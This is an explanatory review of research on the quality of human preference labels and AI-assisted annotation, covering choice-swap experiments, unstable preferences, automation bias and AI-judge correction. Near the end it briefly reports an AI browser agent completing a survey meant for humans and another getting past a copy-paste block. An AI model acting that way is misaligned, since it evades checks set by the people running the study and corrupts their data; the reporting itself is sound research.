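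Whether labellers notice a swap doesn't show how stable their choices are. Someone who chooses the same answer every time might still trust a page that misreports the choice, and someone who chooses almost at random might remember which button they pressed. To measure stability, researchers would need to show people the same pairs again after a delay and count how often their choices changed, which Wu leaves to future work.

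Wu's participants chose the same answer as the existing HH-RLHF label only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If both answers win equally often, the kappas are 0.12 and 0.26 respectively. Wu suggests that, if many labels are unstable, real data may be approaching the level of corruption that halves the margin.

If the old and new labellers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 56.1% agreement would mean that each was right only 67% of the time. But they may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked which answer was more harmful and treated the other as preferred, while Wu asked which was better. Some participants may also have been careless, and many pairs may have been close in quality.

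The comparison with the corruption curve also risks counting the same errors twice. Any mistakes in HH-RLHF were already in the version Wu treated as clean, so the 16.3% and 32.6% are on top of them.

Low agreement may partly explain why so few people objected. A participant who found two answers about equally good had little reason to remember which one they picked, or to complain about seeing the other. Grassi and colleagues likewise found that people were less likely to report a swap after a choice they felt unsure about. Some of these choices may have been constructed preferences, formed only because the task required an answer.

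### Written reasons as a quality check

The experiment helps estimate how often written justifications would reveal reversed labels. Software can reverse labels by accident, much as a code change once flipped the sign of the reward in OpenAI's early training run. If this happened and the company showed labellers their recorded choices and asked for reasons, they would object to 9% of the reversed labels, at the rate in Wu's experiment. A reviewer who compared every justification with both answers could find a further 34.5%, because those justifications describe the answer recorded as rejected. The justifications for the remaining 56.5% would give no sign of the fault.

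Catching 43.5% is enough to make spot checks useful. If the fault affects 5% of labels, a reviewer who reads 100 random justifications has a 36% chance of seeing at least one objection, but an 89% chance of seeing either an objection or a mismatch. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since Wu's raters could see which answer the participant had originally chosen. They would also get false alarms, because labellers sometimes confuse two answers even when the software records their choices correctly.

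Justifications are much weaker evidence that a labeller chose for good reasons. Those that followed unreported swaps were similar in length and timing to those given for unswapped choices, so a reviewer could not have picked them out by apparent effort. The Lucifer example also shows that a specific reason can be invented. The experiment does not show that most reasons are invented when nothing has been swapped. On ordinary trials the chosen answer and the displayed answer are the same, so the experiment gives no way to distinguish a remembered reason from one made up on the spot.

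The task's format probably matters too. Wu's page showed only one answer, whereas nearly all the justifications in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) mention both. Labellers who can see both answers while they write may notice a swap more easily, and their comparisons give a reviewer more to check. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limited justifications to one or two sentences, and their average length fell from 483 characters to 215.

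Wu recommends that labellers state their criteria before choosing, so that they cannot tailor the criteria to the choice. Developers could also require each justification to point to a passage in the answer. That would rule out comments such as "Good response. I like it", which are too vague to check against either answer.

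## Two rating datasets re-examined: do the answers reflect preferences?

Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed that labellers often defend an answer they had rejected, but it did not show whether they had a preference in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no preference. They base this on research into surveys and decision-making, and on a new analysis of two public datasets.

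In their account, training on human feedback rests on three premises:

- People have a preference about the answers they judge.
- The labelling task captures that preference.
- Combining many labels recovers what people want, even when they disagree.

Most research on labeller disagreement questions the last premise, for example by modelling groups separately. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two, because no method of combining labels can recover a preference that the labellers never had.

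### Survey answers without opinions

The best-known evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion comes from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses.

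People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If opinions had gradually changed, the second interview should have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that some people held a fixed opinion and most of the others answered more or less at random. Researchers now call these answers non-attitudes. His model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle housing and electrical power, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate had a settled view.

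Suppose a share c of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin. The share who give the same answer twice is

c + (1 - c)/2.

Setting this to 13/20 gives c = 0.30, so 35 of every 65 people who repeat their answer are guessing. Even among those who give the same answer three times, 37% are guessing. Repeating a question can show how common non-attitudes are in a group, but one matching answer is only weak evidence that a person has a real preference.

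To check whether the questions were badly worded, Converse looked at people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as people's loyalty to a political party, so the questions worked for people who had an opinion. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, agreed that non-attitudes are important but argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention.

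Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two AI answers is often easier than taking a position on housing policy. They expect non-attitudes mainly where labellers judge something abstract or unfamiliar, such as political neutrality or how harmful a technical request is.

### When the question changes the preference

A person can also care about the answer and still have no fixed preference. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. People tend to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning, but focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price. If they were reporting a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing would put the gambles in the same order.

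Slovic argued in a 1995 article, *The construction of preference*, that people usually have no such complete ranking. They form a preference when asked, based on whatever seems relevant at that moment. This preference still contains information about what the person cares about, but a different question might have produced a different preference.

In AI labelling, too, some developers ask for a score for each answer and others ask which of two answers is better. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the two methods give the same result. They took 720 pairs of answers from the Anthropic data that Wu later used and recruited 33 annotators from a postgraduate computer science course. Each annotator scored answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs. The researchers deliberately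 left "quality" undefined.

When the same person compared two answers directly and also scored them individually, the verdicts matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the person preferred an answer in one format but had no preference in the other, and in the remaining 12% the preference reversed. Two different people gave the same verdict 59% of the time when comparing answers directly and 54% when scoring them individually. But as measured by a weighted kappa, which penalises reversals more than ties, people agreed with themselves more than with others (0.50 against about 0.40).

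Agreement between people was similar for pairwise choices and scores, although developers often assume that pairwise choices are more reliable. However, only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A developer who discards "ambiguous" items may therefore be discarding items that are ambiguous only in the format used.

The study does not show how much of the mismatch came from the format, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. Some people might have given a different verdict the second time even if the format had not changed.

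### Four reasons for the same vote

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types. Suppose a user asks whether to tell their sister that they dislike her fiancé. Answer A gives reasons for and against, while answer B advises saying nothing unless he treats her badly. Four labellers choose B.

| Type of response | Why this labeller chose B | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Had no view but had to choose something | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
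| Constructed preference | Had just read a rambling answer, so B's directness stood out | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Wanted A but misread the buttons | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | Wants direct advice and would choose B again | Use the label for training |

The dataset would contain four identical votes. To tell them apart, a developer could repeat the question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers or ask about similar cases. The labeller with a genuine preference should choose B each time, while the others may switch.

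These tests cannot detect when labellers understand the question differently. Suppose the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer. One labeller always takes this to mean "informative" and chooses A, which gives more to think about. Another takes it to mean "easy to act on" and chooses B. Each makes the same choice a week later, in either order and on similar questions, so each passes every consistency test. They may disagree only about what "helpful" means, even though it looks like they want different things from an AI system.

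Researchers could interview labellers about what they took "helpful" to mean, to find out whether they disagree about the word or about what they value. A developer could also ask separately which answer is more informative, which is easier to act on and which the labeller would rather receive. If two labellers who disagreed about which answer was more helpful both say that A is more informative, B is easier to act on and they would rather receive B, their disagreement was about the word. If they still want different answers, they differ in what they value. With many labellers, researchers can also use differential item functioning, a statistical method for finding questions that two groups answer differently even though their other answers suggest similar views.

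Clearer instructions would resolve a disagreement about what the word means, but if the two people have different values, giving them different answers might be justified.

### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues needed repeated judgements of similar things by the same people to look for unstable preferences in real data. Most preference datasets lack these, but the researchers found two they could use.

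For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening message. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers to each new message.

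*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. Everyone rated every request once. Most requests were borderline by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

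The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the researchers matched prompts, while people scored answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, people scored different answers to almost the same prompt, and they may have been right to score them differently.

The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

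The classification depended heavily on the topic. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes because they could not think of a plausible preference about them. They acknowledge that this was a matter of interpretation. They looked only at inconsistent pairs, so the 57% does not estimate the share of all PRISM ratings that are non-attitudes.

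PRISM's design suggests that participants saw the two identical replies in these pairs side by side, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat the scores as ratings from different occasions. In one pair, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and its reply about investing money received scores of 100 and 50. Someone is unlikely to have had that exact exchange twice. PRISM showed two answers from the same model at that stage, so the participant probably saw both replies together and may have assumed that they needed different scores. The difference would then reflect a fault in the task rather than a change of opinion.

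PluriHarms provides a better test, although its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. In four pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, so different scores could be correct. The researchers judged that the other three pairs expressed the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair with similar meaning | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
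|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0, which is hard to defend as a considered judgement. Smaller differences may be reasonable. For example, one of the app requests says that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others might disagree. On the four pairs with a clear difference in harm, 7.9% of ratings put the less harmful request more than 15 points higher.

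### Do the robustness checks help?

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues varied the minimum similarity required between two prompts. The inconsistency rate stayed between 35.7% and 37.3% in PluriHarms and between 54.0% and 55.0% in PRISM.

The PRISM rate in the appendix is much higher than the 19.9% in the main results. At the same similarity threshold, the appendix has 43,933 pairs and the main results have 683, a difference the paper does not adequately explain. The rate also hardly changes when the prompts are identical. If it measured how inconsistently people judge the same thing, it should fall as the pairs become more alike. It probably stays high because people are still scoring different answers.

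Another check adjusted for each person's usual variation by counting a difference only if it was at least twice that person's standard deviation. The rates fell to 21.2% in PRISM and 14.7% in PluriHarms. Some large differences remain under this stricter rule, but the check cannot correct for pairs that deserved different scores.

### Where the 18.6% comes from

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Nobody rated the same request twice, so this analysis measured inconsistency another way.

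Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, the researchers divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They interpreted a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. If each theme contains requests that deserve scores from 10 to 90, the scores of a careful person who rates each request as it deserves will vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, so the ratio is about 1. Someone who gives 80 to everything about crime and 20 to everything about money has a ratio of 0, so the careful person would be less consistent by this measure.

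The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. Those with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with higher ratios. Filtering out either half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

To see how filtering affects majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the first 17 changes came from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

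The paper's discussion also says this came from removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the simulation removed half of all annotators. Removing a random half might also change some verdicts, because so many of the requests are borderline. The simulation did not test this, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes had anything to do with consistency.

An earlier abstract, under the title *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, said that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". The reanalysis supports this statement better than it supports the final abstract's claim that responses often do not reflect genuine preferences.

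### Noise, weak preferences and values

Many judgements are easy, and people make them reliably. Li and colleagues included six obvious cases as a check. The harmful ones scored an average of 92 and the harmless ones 7. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. PluriHarms deliberately concentrates on difficult requests, so its inconsistency rates are probably higher than those in ordinary preference data.

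Inattention could explain some of the inconsistency. This is less likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed attention checks, but someone can pass three checks and still lose concentration during a task that typically takes an hour. Kirk and colleagues also warned that a 100-point slider is demanding and adds noise to a person's ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this unstable choice as a weak preference. But very different groups of labellers can produce the same 75/25 split.

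| What the labellers are like | Choose A | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it three times in four | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half always choose A, and half toss a coin | 75% | 75% |
| Three-quarters always choose A, and a quarter always choose B | 75% | 100% |

If each person answers once, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same lead in all three cases. But if half the labellers choose at random, everyone with an opinion prefers A. If a quarter always choose B, the disagreement is stable and may reflect different values. Asking the same people again would help a developer tell these cases apart.

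Both datasets contain some evidence of stable differences between people. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's harm ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Purely random answers would not be predictable in this way, but the answers of someone who gives everything a high score would be, so the result does not prove that people had a considered view of each request.

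Li and colleagues also found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. In PRISM, people who sent the same message, such as "Does God exist?", still differed in their preferences, although they had not necessarily seen the same answers.

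Filtering by consistency could therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. In PluriHarms, raters with higher ratios were also more lenient about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But if the ratio partly reflects how carefully people distinguish mild requests from serious ones, removing those raters would make the data stricter without making it more accurate. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter would not obviously exclude a particular social group, though it would still exclude many of the more lenient raters.

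Repeating some questions would be a better test than either reanalysis. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing labellers 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 500 of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that labellers without a preference don't have to invent one.

They say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably, but that is optimistic. If someone would give the same answer 75% of the time, the margin of error after 20 repeats is about 19 percentage points. Pooling all 500 repeats reduces it to about four points, which is precise enough to estimate how stable the whole dataset is. But 20 repeats are too few to decide which labellers to remove, except perhaps those who answer almost at random.

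## Two experiments on reviewing AI suggestions

In many labelling tasks, a model now proposes a label for each item, and a person approves or corrects it. Researchers call this pre-annotation. It is appealing because approving a label should be quicker than choosing one, but a labeller with no settled view may simply adopt the model's label.

Two biases can make such a review less independent than it looks. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. An anchored reviewer may think hard about an item and still end up too close to the suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, in which people either follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag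 it.

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In dependent verification, one coder sorts written answers into categories and a second coder, who can see the original codes, checks the result. In experiments by Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012, *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*), these checkers missed at least half of the errors. Independent verification, in which the checker cannot see the original codes, catches more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and introduces mistakes of its own.

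Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, apply four principles from that work to AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it.
- They rely on rules of thumb, such as a first impression of how good the system is.
- Liking or trusting the source of a suggestion can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they don't look for random errors.

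### Choosing themes with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect labels that depend on interpretation. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family and friends. A theme normally counted if at least three of the five ticked it.

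A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, each in a different format: a line of "suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighting on the answer options. The researchers repeated the plain version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions did not save time. The control group took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and the groups with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. Those groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

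Their labels moved a long way towards the model's. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that people also chose.

| Number of the five who had to tick the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover all three formats, so telling people that the tags came from AI made little difference. Requiring a majority did not protect the labels either, because all five people saw the same suggestions.

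The shift could also change what a researcher concludes from the conversations. Without suggestions, people found four excerpts in which someone had based a health decision on data, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's plain suggestions.

### How a model comes to grade itself

Developers often use labels that people have reviewed to measure how accurate a model is. The usual score is F1, a version of which OpenAI used to check HealthBench's judge. It combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the reference labels confirm) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

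F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts. People working alone assign it to 10, and 6 of those are among the model's 20. A second group sees the model's choices first and accepts 10 that the first group had not chosen.

| | People work alone | People see the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts the model labelled | 20 | 20 |
| Excerpts people labelled | 10 | 20 |
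| Excerpts both labelled | 6 | 16 |
| Precision | 30% | 80% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's score can nearly double, with no change in the model's own labels, when the people whose labels it is scored against have seen AI suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was for the theme of health education and support, where GPT-4's score went from 0.20 to 0.76. For discussion of life after the pandemic, GPT-4's score stayed at 0.81, probably because people and GPT-4 already agreed on most of those excerpts.

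The higher scores may be accurate. Nobody had established the correct themes, and crowdworkers choosing among 20 options may have missed some that GPT-4 found. Researchers could test this by grading GPT-4 on labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. If suggestions mainly make people more thorough, GPT-4 should score almost as well on those labels as on labels from people who saw its own suggestions. The test would be imperfect because the two models partly agree. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model scored against the labels of unaided people.

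The same circularity can affect the evaluation of an AI judge. If labellers see the judge's verdicts while producing the reference labels, the judge's agreement with those labels will overstate how well it predicts what people would have chosen on their own.

### Emissions figures with a right answer

Beck and colleagues chose a task in which they could count mistakes. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, they saw a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and judged whether it was correct. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the position and type of the errors.

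They varied three features of the task, with two versions of each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

| Feature | Versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | One click, or also entering the right figure | Fewer rejections with the extra work, but accuracy of 68% against 66% |
| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
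| Payment | Standard, or a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful difference |

People who had to enter a number accepted more wrong suggestions, which is why the abstract presents the extra work as harmful. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, though this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. Having to enter a number seems to have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones.

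An accuracy of 66% to 68% is unimpressive because four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%.

The kind of error mattered far more than anything in the table. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of people accepted one correct suggestion about the company BlackBerry. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know about two ways of reporting emissions from electricity.

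### Did scepticism make people better reviewers?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they missed fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. The pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptical people may differ in other ways that improve performance.

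The task also rewarded scepticism because most of the later suggestions were wrong. As in the formula for spot checks, let p be the share of items that are wrong and s the share of those that a reviewer catches. Let f be the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer fixes every error they catch and replaces every correct label they reject with a wrong one, the review changes accuracy by

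ps - (1 - p)f.

If 4/7 of the AI's suggestions are wrong (p), and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors (s) but rejects 30% of the correct suggestions (f), accuracy rises by 24 percentage points, from 43% to 67%, close to Beck and colleagues' result. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by 25 points, to 70%. To improve labels that are 95% correct, a reviewer who catches 65% of the errors must reject fewer than 3.4% of the correct ones.

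Real reviewers would probably reject less often if most suggestions were right. They might also catch a smaller share of the errors, as people searching luggage do when weapons are rare. A sceptical reviewer who improves a poor model's labels could still make a good model's labels worse.

### Moving towards the truth or towards the model

Schroeder and colleagues included a control group that worked without suggestions, so they could measure how far the suggestions shifted people's labels. They had no correct answers to compare against, so they couldn't tell whether the new labels were better. Beck and colleagues had correct answers and could count the errors people accepted, but without a control group they couldn't tell how many errors people would have made on their own.

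In a much smaller study, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. The experts were more accurate on average with AI, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Some of those reversals may have been ordinary variation, which the study could not measure because the experts did not also repeat the task without AI.

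To measure anchoring, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate - first estimate)/(advice - first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 10/20 = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

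Giving advice about half the weight can be sensible when a question has a right answer and the advice is independent and well meant, because averaging two estimates cancels some of their random error. This does not apply when a developer wants to know which of two answers a labeller prefers. The model has no better information about that preference than the labeller does, so any movement towards its suggestion makes the label a less accurate record of what the labeller thought.

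Suggestions can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in 16 words. Some saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. These people were about as accurate as those without AI help, but they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. If the same happened with safety labels, labellers might wrongly flag more harmless answers while missing fewer harmful ones, and measuring overall accuracy would not reveal this change.

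### When the labeller passes the task to a model

The extreme case of relying on a suggestion is a labeller who secretly asks a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West used typing records and an automatic classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had summarised text with a language model.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. With only 50 people, the true figure for Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. On MTurk, two-fifths of participants had closely related internet addresses,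 so some may have been working together or using several accounts. The gap is still large enough that a single rate for "crowdworkers" would mean little.

Researchers' reports suggest that the problem is widespread. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. That figure does not measure the share of workers who use AI. Of the 44, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin found no such pattern. The people they suspected took longer, if anything, with a median of 607 seconds against 372.

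These measurements concern written answers. Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference labels, because a labeller can copy two answers into a chatbot, read its verdict and click on the winner without pasting anything back. Xu and Malkin's method would miss this unless the labeller admitted it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that one annotator hired to compare research plans was caught using a language model in a pilot. The researchers then added warnings and instructions in white text, which a person would not see but a chatbot would receive if someone copied the task into it.

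Labellers who secretly use AI inflate agreement in the same way as visible suggestions do. Suppose an AI judge agrees with unaided human labels 70% of the time. If a fifth of labellers consult the same model and match its verdict 95% of the time, measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%.

Attempts to stop survey participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number they suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In February 2026 they also tested AI agents that can operate a web browser. When told that the survey needed human answers, Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's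 agent completed the survey in 7 of 30. Claude's agent could get past the block on pasting because it entered text differently.

### What would keep a review independent?

The most direct remedy is to have people judge before they see the suggestion, as the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that this kind of measure reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's reasoning does, at least for one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed. Judging first also means people must do the whole task themselves, so the suggestions no longer save time. This matters little where suggestions save no time anyway, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

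A less expensive option is to show people evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with raters who checked facts in Gemini's answers. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least certain, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the fact-checker was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

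In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A developer who adopts such a tool therefore has to keep comparing raters who use it with raters who don't, to check that it still works.

As with spot checks, developers can plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Adding 100 wrong suggestions to a batch of 2,000 increases the work by 5%, and if reviewers catch 70% of them, developers can estimate the catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Judging by Beck and colleagues' results, a developer who planted only swapped digits would conclude that reviewers catch 82% of errors, even though the same reviewers might miss most errors that require understanding the rules. Ordinary attention checks can't replace planted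 errors, because Schroeder and colleagues' participants passed them about equally often whether or not suggestions had shifted their labels.

Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion is no harder than approving it. The second group has to read each rejected item from scratch, so its work grows with the number of rejections. The evidence for this remedy is modest, since the extra work of correcting rejected suggestions did not reduce accuracy in their experiment. Splitting the work makes most sense where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

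The evidence for choosing sceptical reviewers is weaker, and choosing them can be expensive. Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 for the attitude survey and £1.95 for the task, but only 39% of those surveyed came back. The survey therefore cost about £1.94 for each person who returned, about as much as the task, and keeping only the sceptical half would double that. The cost matters less for labellers who stay for months. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group rather than only sceptics, which is safer when nobody knows how often the model is wrong.

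Experience may help, but the evidence conflicts. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, while Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task lowered their standards of evidence just as much as others. Benk and Miller's participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the pathologists are a better guide to professional reviewers, although there were only 28 of them.

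None of these measures shows how far suggestions have shifted a particular dataset. For that, a developer needs some items labelled by people who never see the suggestions. Labelling a random 200 of 2,000 items this way adds 10% to the number of judgements and provides labels for grading the model that its own suggestions haven't influenced. These labellers should be new to the task, because switching the suggestions off may not be enough. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

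## Using a small human sample to correct an AI judge

Kim writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) that developers usually collect human labels only to show that an AI judge agrees with people. Once agreement looks high enough, they discard the labels and report the judge's results. But the labels can also correct those results if people labelled a random sample of the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts.

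### Working out the corrected rate

Suppose an AI judge passes 7,000 of 10,000 answers, or 70%. Labellers then assess a random sample of 400. For now, assume their labels are correct.

| | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 216 | 64 | 280 |
| Judge fails | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The judge accepts 216 of the 240 good answers (90%) and 64 of the 160 bad ones (40%). If a share p of all 10,000 answers is good, its pass rate should be 0.90p + 0.40(1 - p). Setting this to 0.70 gives p = 0.60. The general formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects, here 60%):

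corrected rate = (pass rate + specificity - 1)/(sensitivity + specificity - 1)

= (0.70 + 0.60 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 - 1) = 60%.

Subtracting the judge's average error from its pass rate gives the same figure. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge's verdict minus the human label is +1 for the 64 bad answers that the judge passed, -1 for the 24 good answers that it failed, and 0 for the rest of the 400. The average is (64 - 24)/400 = 0.10, so the judge's 70% pass rate is ten points too high, and the corrected rate is 60%.

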